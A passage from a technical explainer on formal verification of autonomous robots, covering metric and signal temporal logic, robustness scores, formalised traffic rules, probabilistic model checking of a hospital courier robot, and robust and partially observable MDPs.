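Over dense time, where another moment lies between any two, model checking and satisfiability are undecidable for MTL. Alur, Feder and Henzinger traced this to time windows that contain a single point in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* (1996). For example, G (p → F[5,5] q) requires a q exactly five time units after every p.

One unit of dense time can contain any number of events. A formula with exact windows can require each event to reappear five units later, so a trace can carry an arbitrarily long string of symbols forward, much like a computer's memory. By allowing small changes at each repetition, the formula can describe a run of any program. No algorithm can therefore decide satisfiability for these formulas, because it would also answer questions about programs that are known to be undecidable. In one example from *The Cost of Punctuality*, by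 Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, the number of events must at least double every time unit, so after 32 units the trace must fit more than four billion events into a single unit.

Alur and colleagues banned single-point windows. One can still require a q between 4.9 and 5.1 units later, or in an even narrower window, but not at exactly 5. The resulting logic, metric interval temporal logic (MITL), is decidable. Both problems are EXPSPACE-complete, where EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. If every window starts at zero or has no upper end, as with the ten-minute deadline, the complexity drops to PSPACE, the same class as for LTL.

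Exact windows do not always make checking impossible. Bouyer and colleagues compare several restricted versions of MTL over dense time and infinite traces:

| Logic | Restriction | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | No windows | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| MITL | No single-point windows | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Bounded-MTL | Only windows of finite length | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| coFlat-MTL | Only LTL formulas in certain places beside an endless window | EXPSPACE | Undecidable |
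| MTL | None | Undecidable | Undecidable |

coFlat-MTL can express the requirement that whenever a process requests a lock, it gets the lock within one time unit and releases it exactly one unit later.

Changing the model of time can also make MTL decidable. If a digital clock counts ticks, full MTL is EXPSPACE-complete, but two events "exactly five ticks" apart may really be 4.1 or 5.9 time units apart. *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Konur, 2010) reports that satisfiability is decidable for finite traces over dense time, even with exact windows, though the computation required grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

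### Why checking a recording is cheap

A monitor checks one trace and does not search for others. On a recorded signal, it can check an exact window of five seconds by looking up the value five seconds later. Monitoring also works when the system is a black box, which matters because verification is often undecidable for models with continuous quantities.

Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, present an algorithm whose running time grows linearly with the number of samples. It works from the innermost subformulas outwards, computing a new signal for each. For F[0,600], it must find the highest value in the next 600 seconds at every moment. To do this, it keeps a list of candidates and deletes a sample as soon as a later one in the window is at least as high. Each sample enters and leaves the list at most once, so a longer window does not take more time.

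### A score instead of a verdict

A robot that passes someone at 0.51 metres and one that keeps two metres away both satisfy G (distance > 0.5). To tell them apart, Fainekos and Pappas proposed a robustness score, which measures how far a signal is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. Donzé and colleagues define it recursively:

| Formula | Score at time *t* |
|---|---|
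| x > c | x(*t*) − c |
| ¬φ | minus the score of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| G[a,b] φ | the minimum score of φ in the window |
| F[a,b] φ | the maximum score of φ in the window |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each *t*′ in the window, the smaller of ψ's score at *t*′ and φ's minimum score from *t* to *t*′; then the maximum of these |

Suppose the courier's sensor measures distances of 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 metres. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives margins of 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. "Always" takes the minimum, so the score is 0.1.

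A positive score means that the signal satisfies the formula, a negative score means that it violates the formula, and a score of zero is inconclusive. When the score is positive, any signal that differs from the recorded one by less than the score at every moment also satisfies the formula. Here that tolerance is 0.1 metres, so a sensor error of 5 centimetres would not change the result. The algorithm assumes that the distance changes linearly between samples, so it would miss someone who stepped close to the robot and back between two measurements.

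According to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), this minimum-and-maximum score is still the most commonly used one in testing and monitoring.

### Searching for failures and planning

Falsification is the search for a situation where the system violates its specification. Suppose a tester simulates the courier and varies when a pedestrian steps out of a doorway. Stepping out after 2, 3 and 4 seconds gives scores of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.1. A yes-or-no monitor would return "true" all three times, but the falling scores suggest trying 5 seconds next. If the score there is negative, the tester has found a counterexample. Ordinary optimisation software can run this search because the task is to minimise the score.

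Simulation is often the slow part of testing. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2017) monitor each run as it happens, so a tester can stop it once the outcome is clear, and they report that this saves far more time than the monitoring takes. A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, although it is more reassuring if every run had a high score.

A planner predicts the signals that different actions would produce and picks the actions with the highest score, so it chooses a route with a margin of 0.4 metres over one with 0.1 metres.

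### Where the score misleads

The score depends only on the worst moment. A robot that stays 0.6 metres from people the whole time scores 0.1, the same as the courier that came that close once. This is called masking, and it is a problem especially for learning algorithms, because improving any moment other than the worst leaves the score unchanged.

The score also mixes units. Suppose the courier has a margin of 0.1 metres on distance and 0.3 metres per second on its speed limit. The score for both requirements together is the smaller margin, 0.1 for distance. If an engineer switches the distance to centimetres, its margin becomes 10, and the score becomes 0.3, the margin for speed. The score's sign is still right, but searches and planners also rely on its size.

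*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a car that must either keep its speed below 50 or bring its engine above 2,700 revolutions per minute. The speed part can score at most 50 and the engine part at most 2,100. A speed score of 45 is therefore close to the maximum, but dividing it by 2,100 gives about 0.02, which looks like a near failure. The paper instead divides by the range of the part that determines the score, which gives 0.9. This requires knowing the range of every signal in advance.

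One proposed remedy for masking, from *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020), replaces the minimum with a weighted average. When all margins ρᵢ are positive and the smallest is ρₘ, the score is

Σ wᵢρᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−ν(ρᵢ − ρₘ)/ρₘ).

The smallest margin gets the most weight, and the average approaches the ordinary minimum as the parameter ν grows. The sign of the average still shows whether the requirement is met. With ν = 1, the courier scores 0.137 and the robot that is always at 0.6 metres scores 0.1, so they are no longer tied.

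But the courier's new score is no longer a tolerance, because a sensor error of 0.12 metres is smaller than the score yet could hide a violation at the third sample. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications* (2022) also points out that this type of score can fall when a margin rises. For two moments with margins of 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 0.127, but for 0.1 and 0.7 it is only 0.101. A planner that maximised the score would therefore pass the second person at 0.7 metres rather than 1.2. The same paper notes that another smooth version of the minimum avoids masking but can have the wrong sign, which is worse for a safety requirement.

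### Traffic rules and recorded driving

In 2020 Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated rules for German motorways into MTL. They drew on the German traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Slightly simplified, their rule on following distance is:

G ((same lane ∧ vehicle ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3] cut-in) → safe distance)

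The operator O means "at some point in the past", so a driver has three seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in. The safe distance is the gap that prevents a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. With the researchers' values for braking and reaction time, and speeds in metres per second, it is *v*²/20 − *u*²/21 + 0.3*v* metres, where *v* is the speed of the vehicle behind and *u* is the speed of the vehicle ahead. If both drive at 108 kilometres per hour, the gap must be about 11 metres.

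The team checked more than 2,500 vehicles, mainly from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each vehicle's recording lasts several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 37.08% |
| Stay within the speed limits | 22.08% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 5.07% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 0.83% |
| Do not impede the flow of traffic | 0.21% |
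| Do not stop; do not turn round or reverse; leave an emergency lane | 0% |
| At least one of these rules | 63.44% |

The zeros mean little, because these situations never came up in the recordings, and a vehicle counts as obeying a rule that never applies to it. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a later study of junctions by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, finds that about 90 per cent of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule, although most of them never passed a stop sign. Counting only the cases to which a rule applies is more informative. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which uses LTL, does this for lane changes and finds that, in both German and Chinese recordings, about one in four leaves too little distance to the vehicle behind.

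The violation rates also depend on thresholds the researchers had to choose. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds suits a computer better than a human driver. With a full second, the required gap at 108 kilometres per hour would be 32 metres instead of 11, and more drivers would fail. By contrast, *Encoding and monitoring responsibility sensitive safety rules* expresses a different definition of safe driving in STL and finds few violations using its own traffic data and parameters. A project in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) handles vague terms more cautiously by translating each of 111 German rules into two versions, one that safely detects compliance and one that safely detects violations. Borderline cases get no verdict, which seems fair when the law is unclear.

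*TrafficSignBench* (2026) provides automatic checkers for 34 traffic signs and shows that current driving planners can comply poorly with the signs even when they do well on standard measures such as collision rate. Where rules conflict, as Singapore's do at a badly parked car, a checker also needs a ranking of the rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark with STL objectives, adds up a fixed weight for each objective the car violates. In its example, a collision counts 8 and too little clearance on the right counts 1, so a run with both scores 9. This avoids comparing violations measured in different units, but it counts a light scrape as much as a serious crash.

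### Noisy sensors and learned policies

All these checks assume that the signals are roughly right. The robustness score allows for small errors in the courier's distance sensor, but not for a camera system that fails to detect a person, since the measured distance may then be wrong by several metres.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a logic that applies temporal operators directly to embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents an image. This avoids the learned modules that turn camera images into propositions, which Kapoor and colleagues argue are often brittle and computationally demanding. In tests on robot manipulation tasks, the monitor's verdicts closely matched the true ones. The monitor still relies on a neural network, though, and if the network gives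 two very different scenes similar embeddings, the formula cannot distinguish them.

STL can also guide a learned system while it acts. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) places STL formulas between a vision-language model, which interprets the instructions, and the robot's low-level control. The formulas constrain the robot's movements, and a monitor reports violations so that the system can replan. On a benchmark that tests robots under changed conditions, the system succeeded in 54 to 89 per cent of attempts in five of six settings, well ahead of the learned policies it was compared with, but this is far from a guarantee of success. Manganaris and colleagues describe the same trade-off more generally, noting that monitoring learned policies scales well but gives weaker guarantees than verification.

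If random sensor errors have no upper limit, no margin can rule out a violation with certainty, and a margin of 0.1 metres is only enough most of the time. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), the specification or the guarantee then has to be probabilistic.

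## Probability thresholds on behaviour: probabilistic temporal logic

When corridors block at random and sensors sometimes fail, a designer often cannot require a robot to succeed every time, only often enough. The hospital wants the courier to reach the ward without crashing with a probability of at least 0.95. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994, expresses this as

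P≥0.95 [¬crash U ward].

### Why a probability needs a policy

PCTL formulas are true or false of Markov chains. A Markov chain consists of labelled states and, for each state, the probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state. Multiplying them along a finite trace gives the probability of that trace.

The courier's model is a Markov decision process (MDP) rather than a Markov chain, because the robot can choose between two routes in the pharmacy. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines an MDP as a finite set of labelled states with one starting state, a finite set of actions, and a function δ. For each state and each action available there, δ gives a probability distribution over the next states.

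An MDP does not specify how likely the robot is to choose each action, so it does not determine a single probability of a crash. The probability is 0 if the robot always takes the long route and about 0.022 if it always takes the short one. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has a single crash probability. The alternative is to compute the highest or lowest probability that any policy can achieve.

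Verification considers the worst case, since an MDP satisfies P≥0.95 [φ] only if every policy meets the threshold. Synthesis needs just one policy that does. Suppose the robot must reach the ward within two steps with probability at least 0.95, written in PCTL as P≥0.95 [F≤2 ward]. The worst policy succeeds with probability 0.90 and the best with probability 0.97, so verification fails but synthesis succeeds. If the robot has three steps, the worst policy succeeds with probability 0.956, so verification succeeds too.

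### Formulas with thresholds

PCTL replaces CTL's quantifiers A and E with the operator P and a threshold. The brackets after P contain one temporal operator, which may have a limit on the number of steps. Formulas can also be nested:

P≥1 [G (blocked → P≥0.9 [F≤2 ward])]

This means that, with probability 1, whenever the robot meets a blocked corridor, it has at least a 0.9 chance of reaching the ward within two steps. A robot that always takes the short route satisfies the formula, because it returns to the pharmacy and then reaches the ward with probability 0.90. A robot that switches to the long route after a blockage violates the formula, because its chance is only 0.70.

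Some formulas with probability thresholds are equivalent to CTL formulas. P>0 [F crash] means the same as EF crash, that a crash is possible. But P≥1 [F ward] is weaker than AF ward, because it allows traces that never reach the ward as long as their total probability is zero.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues also describe an operator R for expected values, such as the average number of steps or the energy used. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) includes an example similar to the courier, in which a mail-delivery robot must make more than eight moves on average before its battery runs out. The courier needs 1/0.70, or about 1.43, steps on average to reach the ward by the long route. The average for the short route is not finite, because a crashed robot never arrives. A checker therefore first searches the model for the states that reach the target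 with probability 1.

### The courier, step by step

Let vₖ(s) be the highest probability of reaching the ward within *k* steps from state *s*. A crash is final, so a robot that reaches the ward cannot have crashed on the way. At the start, v₀ is 1 in the ward and 0 everywhere else. The values for the ward and the crash never change, and for the other states

vₖ₊₁(s) = max over actions *a* of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · vₖ(s′),

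where the sum runs over all next states *s*′. Repeating this calculation is called value iteration, and replacing "max" with "min" gives the worst case. For the courier it becomes

vₖ₊₁(pharmacy) = max(0.90 + 0.08 · vₖ(blocked), 0.70 + 0.30 · vₖ(pharmacy))

vₖ₊₁(blocked) = vₖ(pharmacy).

| Steps left | Short route now | Long route now | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
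| 2 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.991 |

With one step left, the robot should take the short route. With two steps left, it should try the long route first, because if that fails, it is back in the pharmacy with one step left for the short route. If it tried the short route first and found the corridor blocked, it would spend the second step getting back. The best action depends on how many steps are left, so the policy has to count them.

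Without a deadline, a robot that always takes the short route succeeds with probability *p* = 0.90 + 0.08*p*, so *p* = 0.90/0.92, or about 0.978. For the long route, *p* = 0.70 + 0.30*p*, so *p* = 1. Every policy succeeds with a probability between these two values, so all of them meet the hospital's threshold of 0.95. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that for reaching a target without a deadline, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, so the policy no longer needs to count steps.

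The trace in which the robot returns to the pharmacy for ever still exists, but its probability is zero, so P≥1 [F ward] is true without the fairness assumption that LTL needed. Any positive chance of getting through would give the same result as 0.70, but a lower chance means a longer wait. If the long route worked once in 1,000 attempts, the robot would need 1,000 steps on average.

### When to stop iterating

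Without a deadline, value iteration could run forever, each round bringing the result closer to the true probability from below. A common rule is to stop once a round changes the values by less than some tolerance, but the result may still be far from the true probability.

If the only open route is the long one, which works once in 1,000 attempts, the true probability of eventually reaching the ward is 1. With a tolerance of one millionth, the iteration stops after about 6,900 rounds and returns 0.999, so the error is a thousand times the tolerance. Underestimating the highest crash probability in this way is dangerous because it makes the robot look safer than it is.

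According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule for standard value iteration until about a decade ago. Two groups then independently found the same remedy, which is to compute an upper bound as well as a lower one and stop when the two are close enough.

An upper bound that starts at 1 may never come down. Suppose the robot may either wait in the pharmacy or take the short route. Its best probability then satisfies *p* = max(*p*, 0.90 + 0.08*p*). The true value of 0.978 solves this equation, but so does 1, so the bound stays at 1. The checker first has to transform the model so that only one solution remains. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) instead runs the ordinary iteration, guesses an upper bound from the result and checks the guess, which may take several attempts. The same paper reports that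 the simple stopping rule was accurate enough in most case studies. A sound method is still worth using when a result lies close to a safety threshold.

### What the checks cost

A PCTL checker works upwards from the smallest subformulas, as a CTL checker does, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the model and linear in the length of the formula. Linear programming can find the optimal probabilities exactly, but Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that tools mostly use value iteration because it scales better to large models.

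LTL formulas inside the P operator take more computation to check. Ordinary LTL checking uses a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which does not work for computing probabilities because the correct choice of transition can depend on random outcomes that have not yet occurred. The checker therefore needs a deterministic automaton, which has no such choices but can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

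The checker combines this automaton with the MDP and looks for end components, which are sets of states that the robot can stay in forever under some policy. The courier's MDP has two, the ward and the crash. The pharmacy and the blocked corridor do not form one, because both routes can lead out of them. Under every policy, the robot therefore ends up in the ward or in a crash with probability 1, and any question about its long-run behaviour can be answered from the probability of reaching each.

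LTL model checking on MDPs is 2EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs doubly exponential time in the length of the formula in the worst case. On Markov chains it is PSPACE-complete, the same as for systems without probabilities. The higher complexity on MDPs comes from combining probabilistic transitions with nondeterministic choices. The running time is still polynomial in the size of the model, so checking short formulas remains practical, as in ordinary LTL model checking.

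### Whether any system could meet the requirements

Before ordering a robot, a hospital might want to know whether its requirements are consistent, which means asking whether any Markov chain satisfies them all. For CTL, the search for a model can stop at exponential size, because every satisfiable formula has a model no larger than that. PCTL has no such limit, because some satisfiable formulas have only infinite models. For example,

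P>0 [G (¬crash ∧ P>0 [F crash])]

means that the robot has some chance of never crashing even though a crash always remains possible. In a finite chain, there would be a number of steps *n* and a probability *q* > 0 such that the robot crashes within *n* steps with probability at least *q*, wherever it is on such a trace. Its chance of surviving *m* of these periods would be at most (1 − *q*)ᵐ, which approaches zero. An infinite chain can satisfy the formula if the robot keeps getting safer. If its chance of crashing is 1/4 on the first trip, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, it never crashes with a probability of about 0.58.

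Researchers therefore ask two questions: whether a formula has a finite model, and whether it has any model at all.

A program can test whether a formula has a model with at most *n* states by treating the transition probabilities as unknowns in a set of equations and inequalities. Trying *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on will find a finite model if there is one, but the search never ends if there is none. *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for PCTL is Undecidable* (Chodil and Kučera, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide for every formula whether a finite model exists, and that no computable function of a formula's length limits the size of its smallest finite model. Chodil and Kučera (2026) later published the result in the *Journal of the ACM*. It applies even to formulas of the form φ ∧ P≥1 [G ψ] in which φ and ψ look at most two steps ahead. Real requirements often have this form, with a starting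 condition and a rule that must always hold.

The 2024 construction does not settle the question for unrestricted models, because its formulas always have a model and the only question is whether a finite one exists. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable*, a preprint from April 2024, announced both results, but Chodil and Kučera (2025) settled the general case. Kučera's 2026 slides, which have the same title as the preprint, date the finite result to 2024 and the general result to 2025.

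Chakraborty and Katoen (2015) had earlier claimed, in *On the Hardness of PCTL Satisfiability*, that the problem was undecidable, but they withdrew the paper a month later because of "a crucial error in Theorem 2". Their conclusion turned out to be right despite the faulty proof.

### How the proof works

The 2025 proof uses counter machines, simple programs with two counters. Each instruction can test a counter for zero and raise or lower the counters by one. Such machines can simulate any computer program. For each machine, Chodil and Kučera construct a PCTL formula that has a model exactly when the machine has a computation that returns to certain instructions infinitely often. Whether such a computation exists is highly undecidable, so PCTL satisfiability is too.

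Each relevant state in the model represents one moment of the computation. A label can record the current instruction, but a formula has only finitely many labels, and a counter can hold any whole number. The proof therefore stores each counter as a pair of probabilities (*x*, *y*), which are the chances of two particular kinds of behaviour from that state. Adding one to the counter changes the pair to

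(λ / (1 − x), λy / (1 − x)).

With λ = 14/225 and the pair (1/12, 1/15) for zero, the first few numbers are:

| Counter | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0667 |
| 1 | 0.0679 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 0.0668 | 0.0003 |

(The paper prints λ as 14/255, but the range it gives for *x*, from 1/15 to 14/15, requires 14/225.)

A single probability would not be enough to store a counter's value, because PCTL can constrain only its average over the possible next states. If the value were stored as 0.5, a model could replace the correct next state with two equally likely states with values 0.4 and 0.6. The average would still be 0.5, so the formula would remain true, but neither state would hold the correct value.

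Pairs solve this problem because the pairs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, plotted as points, are corners of a convex region, and other parts of the formula keep all relevant pairs inside that region. A corner cannot be the average of other points in the region, so every possible next state must hold exactly the right pair.

### Consistency checks that remain

The 2025 result means that no proof system can prove every PCTL formula that is true in all Markov chains without also proving some that aren't. If such a system existed, a program could list its proofs and eventually confirm every valid formula, which the theorem rules out. The 2024 result rules out the same kind of proof system for formulas that are true in all finite chains.

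For engineers, there can be no general test of whether a set of PCTL requirements is consistent. Algorithms do exist for some restricted sets:

- If all thresholds are 0 or 1, the problem is EXPTIME-complete.
- If every operator has a step limit, Chakraborty and Katoen, in *On the Satisfiability of Some Simple Probabilistic Logics*, give an algorithm that runs in nondeterministic exponential time. It could detect, for example, that a 0.95 chance of reaching the ward within three steps contradicts a 0.10 chance of not having reached it by then.

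Engineers can also search for small models of a specification, which *Bounded Satisfiability for PCTL* recommends as a sanity check when a system is already known to meet that specification. Its example is a network whose specification allows for failures and recovery. If the specification accidentally lets the network fail again immediately after every recovery, a tiny model can satisfy it without doing anything useful. A search could find this model even if a model of a working network would be much too large to construct.

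A model that satisfies all the requirements also shows that they are consistent. By taking the long route first and then, if necessary, the short one, the courier reaches the ward within two steps with probability 0.97 and crashes in those steps with probability 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006. A hospital's requirements are therefore consistent if it asks for a probability of at least 0.95 that the courier arrives within two steps and at most 0.01 that it crashes in those steps.

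### PRISM, Storm and a farm robot

PRISM and Storm are two of the main programs for these calculations. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM as widely used and user-friendly, with a graphical interface, and Storm as built for speed and low memory use. Such tools usually hold the whole model in memory and compute the probabilities numerically.

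Statistical model checkers instead simulate many random runs and estimate the probability from them. For a courier that always takes the short route, 10,000 runs would usually give an estimate within 0.003 of the true 0.978. This avoids storing every state, but it needs a fixed policy, and rare events take a great many runs to estimate.

Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, used PRISM to study a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light at night. The light controls mildew but harms human eyes. The riskiest situation is when the robot is moving from one row to the next and does not detect a person approaching from the side.

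The team described the person, the robot and the object detector as three state machines, and a tool translated them into a Markov chain for PRISM. The main query asks how likely it is that, at step *t*, a person is within three metres of the robot while it is changing rows:

P=? [F (person in red zone ∧ robot changing rows ∧ ticks = t)]

The tool ran 229 instances of PRISM, one for each property. Adam and colleagues varied both the detector and the person's behaviour. The best detector recognises a person with probability 0.99, near or far. An ordinary detector does so with probability 0.4 beyond seven metres and 0.7 between three and seven metres. In the third case, there is no working detector. These variations let them compare the benefits of a more expensive detector with those of a better warning system early in the design process, when changes are still cheap.

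The translation generated a larger model than the team had initially expected, because the model includes every interaction between the state machines. The team still preferred translation to writing the model directly in PRISM, where they found it difficult to represent a person, a robot and a detector that each move at their own pace.

### What a threshold leaves out

**Severity.** The requirement P≥0.95 [F≤2 ward] treats a late delivery and a crash as equally bad. The policy with the best chance of success, 0.97, is late with probability 0.024 and crashes with probability 0.006. Always taking the long route succeeds with probability only 0.91 but never crashes. If a crash is more than 11 times as bad as a late delivery, the long route is better overall, even though it misses the threshold.

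Adam and colleagues calculate risk as severity multiplied by probability, as is usual in safety engineering. The R operator can express this as an expected cost, but someone then has to decide how many late deliveries are as bad as one injured patient. The hospital could instead set separate limits, such as a probability of at least 0.95 for delivery within two steps and at most 0.005 for a crash. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe multi-objective model checking, which looks for a policy that meets several such limits at once.

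A random mixture of the two policies above meets both limits, although neither policy does so alone. The robot takes the long route first. If it has to turn back, it takes the short route with probability 2/3 and the long route otherwise. Under this mixed policy, it reaches the ward in time with probability 0.95 and crashes with probability 0.004.

These figures are for a single delivery. At 0.006 per delivery, the chance of at least one crash in 100 deliveries is about 45 per cent, so whoever sets a threshold also has to state the period it covers.

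**Who bears the risk.** If ten wards order equally often, a robot can achieve an overall success rate of 0.95 with a rate of 1.0 at nine wards and only 0.50 at the tenth. Separate formulas for each ward would reveal this if the model distinguishes between them. The farm robot may meet trained workers, visitors and children, and Adam and colleagues calculate the risk separately for three types of behaviour, including that of a person determined to reach the robot, perhaps out of curiosity and unaware of the danger. An average over everyone on the farm could look acceptable even if such a person were in serious danger.

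The movement probabilities in the farm model are assumptions. A person who is aware of the risk moves into the next zone with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, and a less aware person does so with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. Multiplying each set gives the chance that the person walks straight up to the robot if nothing else intervenes, which is 0.075 for the aware person and 0.245 for the less aware one. Using the second set instead of the first therefore more than triples the chance. The mail-delivery robot's model makes all available moves equally likely.

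The courier's threshold is just as sensitive. If the short route ends in a crash 5 times in 100 instead of 2, and in the ward 87 times instead of 90, a robot that always takes it succeeds with probability 0.87/0.92, or about 0.946, which is below the 0.95 threshold. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a radiation-inspection robot and leaves the probability of entering a forbidden zone as a parameter, so engineers can repeat the check with different values. They still have to decide which values are plausible and, when a probability is unknown, represent that uncertainty in the model.

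## Unknown probabilities and hidden states

In the courier's model, the short route ends in a crash with probability exactly 0.02. An MDP can represent this because the odds are known, even though the outcome of a single trip is not. A real hospital may know only that the crash probability is between 0.01 and 0.05, which requires a robust MDP. Its robot may also be unable to tell whether the parcel it came for is on the shelf, and a hidden state like this needs a partially observable MDP (POMDP). More recorded trips would narrow the probability range but would not help the robot find the parcel, whereas a better sensor would help it find the parcel but would not narrow the range.

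### Odds known only within limits

A robust MDP replaces the single transition function δ with a set of possible ones. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a game. The agent picks actions, and an adversary called "nature" picks the transition function from the set that is worst for the agent. An interval MDP is a robust MDP in which each transition has a lower and an upper bound, and nature may choose any probabilities within the bounds that add up to 1. Suppose the hospital knows this much about the short route:

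| Outcome | Lowest | Assumed so far | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Blocked | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Crash | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Robust value iteration adds a minimum to the formula for ordinary value iteration:

vₖ₊₁(s) = max over actions *a* of min over allowed *p* of Σ p(s′) · vₖ(s′),

where *p* ranges over the probability distributions that the intervals allow for *s* and *a*. Finding the minimum takes little work. Nature gives each outcome its lower bound, which for the short route uses up 0.90, and then hands out the remaining 0.10 to the worst outcomes first. The crash gets 0.04 and reaches its upper bound of 0.05. The blocked corridor gets the other 0.06 and reaches 0.10, so the ward stays at 0.85.

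With two steps, the best policy is still to take the long route first and the short route if that fails. It now guarantees a probability of 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.955, down from 0.97, so it no longer meets the requirement P≥0.96 [F≤2 ward]. The real hospital may still satisfy the requirement, since the most favourable odds give 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.985. The hospital can collect more data to find out whether it does. More data would not help with a threshold of 0.99, because even the most favourable odds fall short of it.

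Without a deadline, a robot that always takes the short route now has a worst-case probability of 0.85/0.90, or about 0.944, which is below the 0.95 threshold. The long route still meets the threshold, so the hospital can no longer leave the choice of route open.

Many algorithms also require that nature cannot reduce a transition's probability to 0. If the long route's probability of success could be anywhere from 0 to 0.70, nature could choose 0 and keep the robot in the pharmacy for ever.

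### What independence assumes

The calculation assumes that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently, a condition called rectangularity. In real systems, they are often linked. Suppose a robot has to cross an east and a west corridor, and a crowd of visitors is always in one or the other. The robot gets through the crowded corridor with probability 0.85 and the empty one with probability 0.95, so its chance of crossing both is 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.81. A model with a separate interval for each corridor allows both to be crowded at once, which gives a worst-case probability of 0.85², or about 0.72.

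The lower figure is still a valid guarantee, because assuming independence only adds possible combinations of probabilities, but it may be too low to be useful. Keeping the link makes the computation harder. Suilen and colleagues report that when rewards are discounted, so that later ones count for less, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time if the intervals are independent. If they are linked, the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

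Another modelling choice is whether nature may change the probabilities each time the robot returns to the pharmacy. Suilen and colleagues cite a proof that, for discounted rewards, this choice makes no difference if the uncertainty is independent and both the robot and nature use policies that depend only on the current state.

### Learning the intervals from data

The bounds usually come from counting. If 90 of 100 recorded trips by the short route reached the ward, the standard Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.82 to 0.95. With 900 of 1,000 trips, the interval narrows to between 0.88 and 0.92. Estimating the probability of a rare event takes a lot of data. A robot that has not crashed in 100 trips could still have a crash probability of up to 0.036.

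A model may contain thousands of intervals, and each can miss the true value. The usual remedy, described in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026), is to divide the permitted error among all the transitions. For 95 per cent confidence in a model with 1,000 transitions, each interval may be wrong with probability at most 0.00005, which makes it about twice as wide as an ordinary 95 per cent interval. The true MDP then lies within the learned model with probability at least 0.95, and when it does, a policy's worst-case result also holds in the real system. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) proves the same kind of guarantee for models that describe a state by several variables, which keeps large models compact.

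Schnitzer and colleagues also show how to use known relationships between transition probabilities. In their example, a Mars rover communicates through two satellite channels of unknown reliability, θ₁ and θ₂. At each position, a message gets through with probability *v*₁θ₁ + *v*₂θ₂, where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are known. Each interval learned at one position therefore limits the possible values of θ₁ and θ₂, which narrows the intervals at all other positions, even those the rover has never visited. Finding a robust policy for the resulting model is NP-hard in general, so they solve slightly looser versions of the problem that keep the guarantee. On standard benchmarks, these gave much tighter estimates than separate intervals did.

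All of this assumes that the odds stay the same. Trips recorded at night would give narrow intervals that say little about visiting hours.

### States the robot cannot see

A POMDP is an MDP with a finite set of observations and a function O, where O(s, o) is the probability of observing *o* in state *s*. It also has an initial belief state, a probability distribution over the states the system may start in. The agent sees only the observations. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it updates its belief state *b* by Bayes' rule:

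b′(s′) = O(s′, o) · Σ b(s) · δ(s, a)(s′) / N

The sum runs over all states *s*, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the courier believes with probability 0.95 that a parcel is on the shelf, and its sensor is right 90 per cent of the time. Looking does not move the parcel, so each state's probability is simply multiplied by the chance of the reading in that state:

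| Reading | On the shelf | Not on the shelf | New probability that it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 | 0.855/0.860 ≈ 0.994 |
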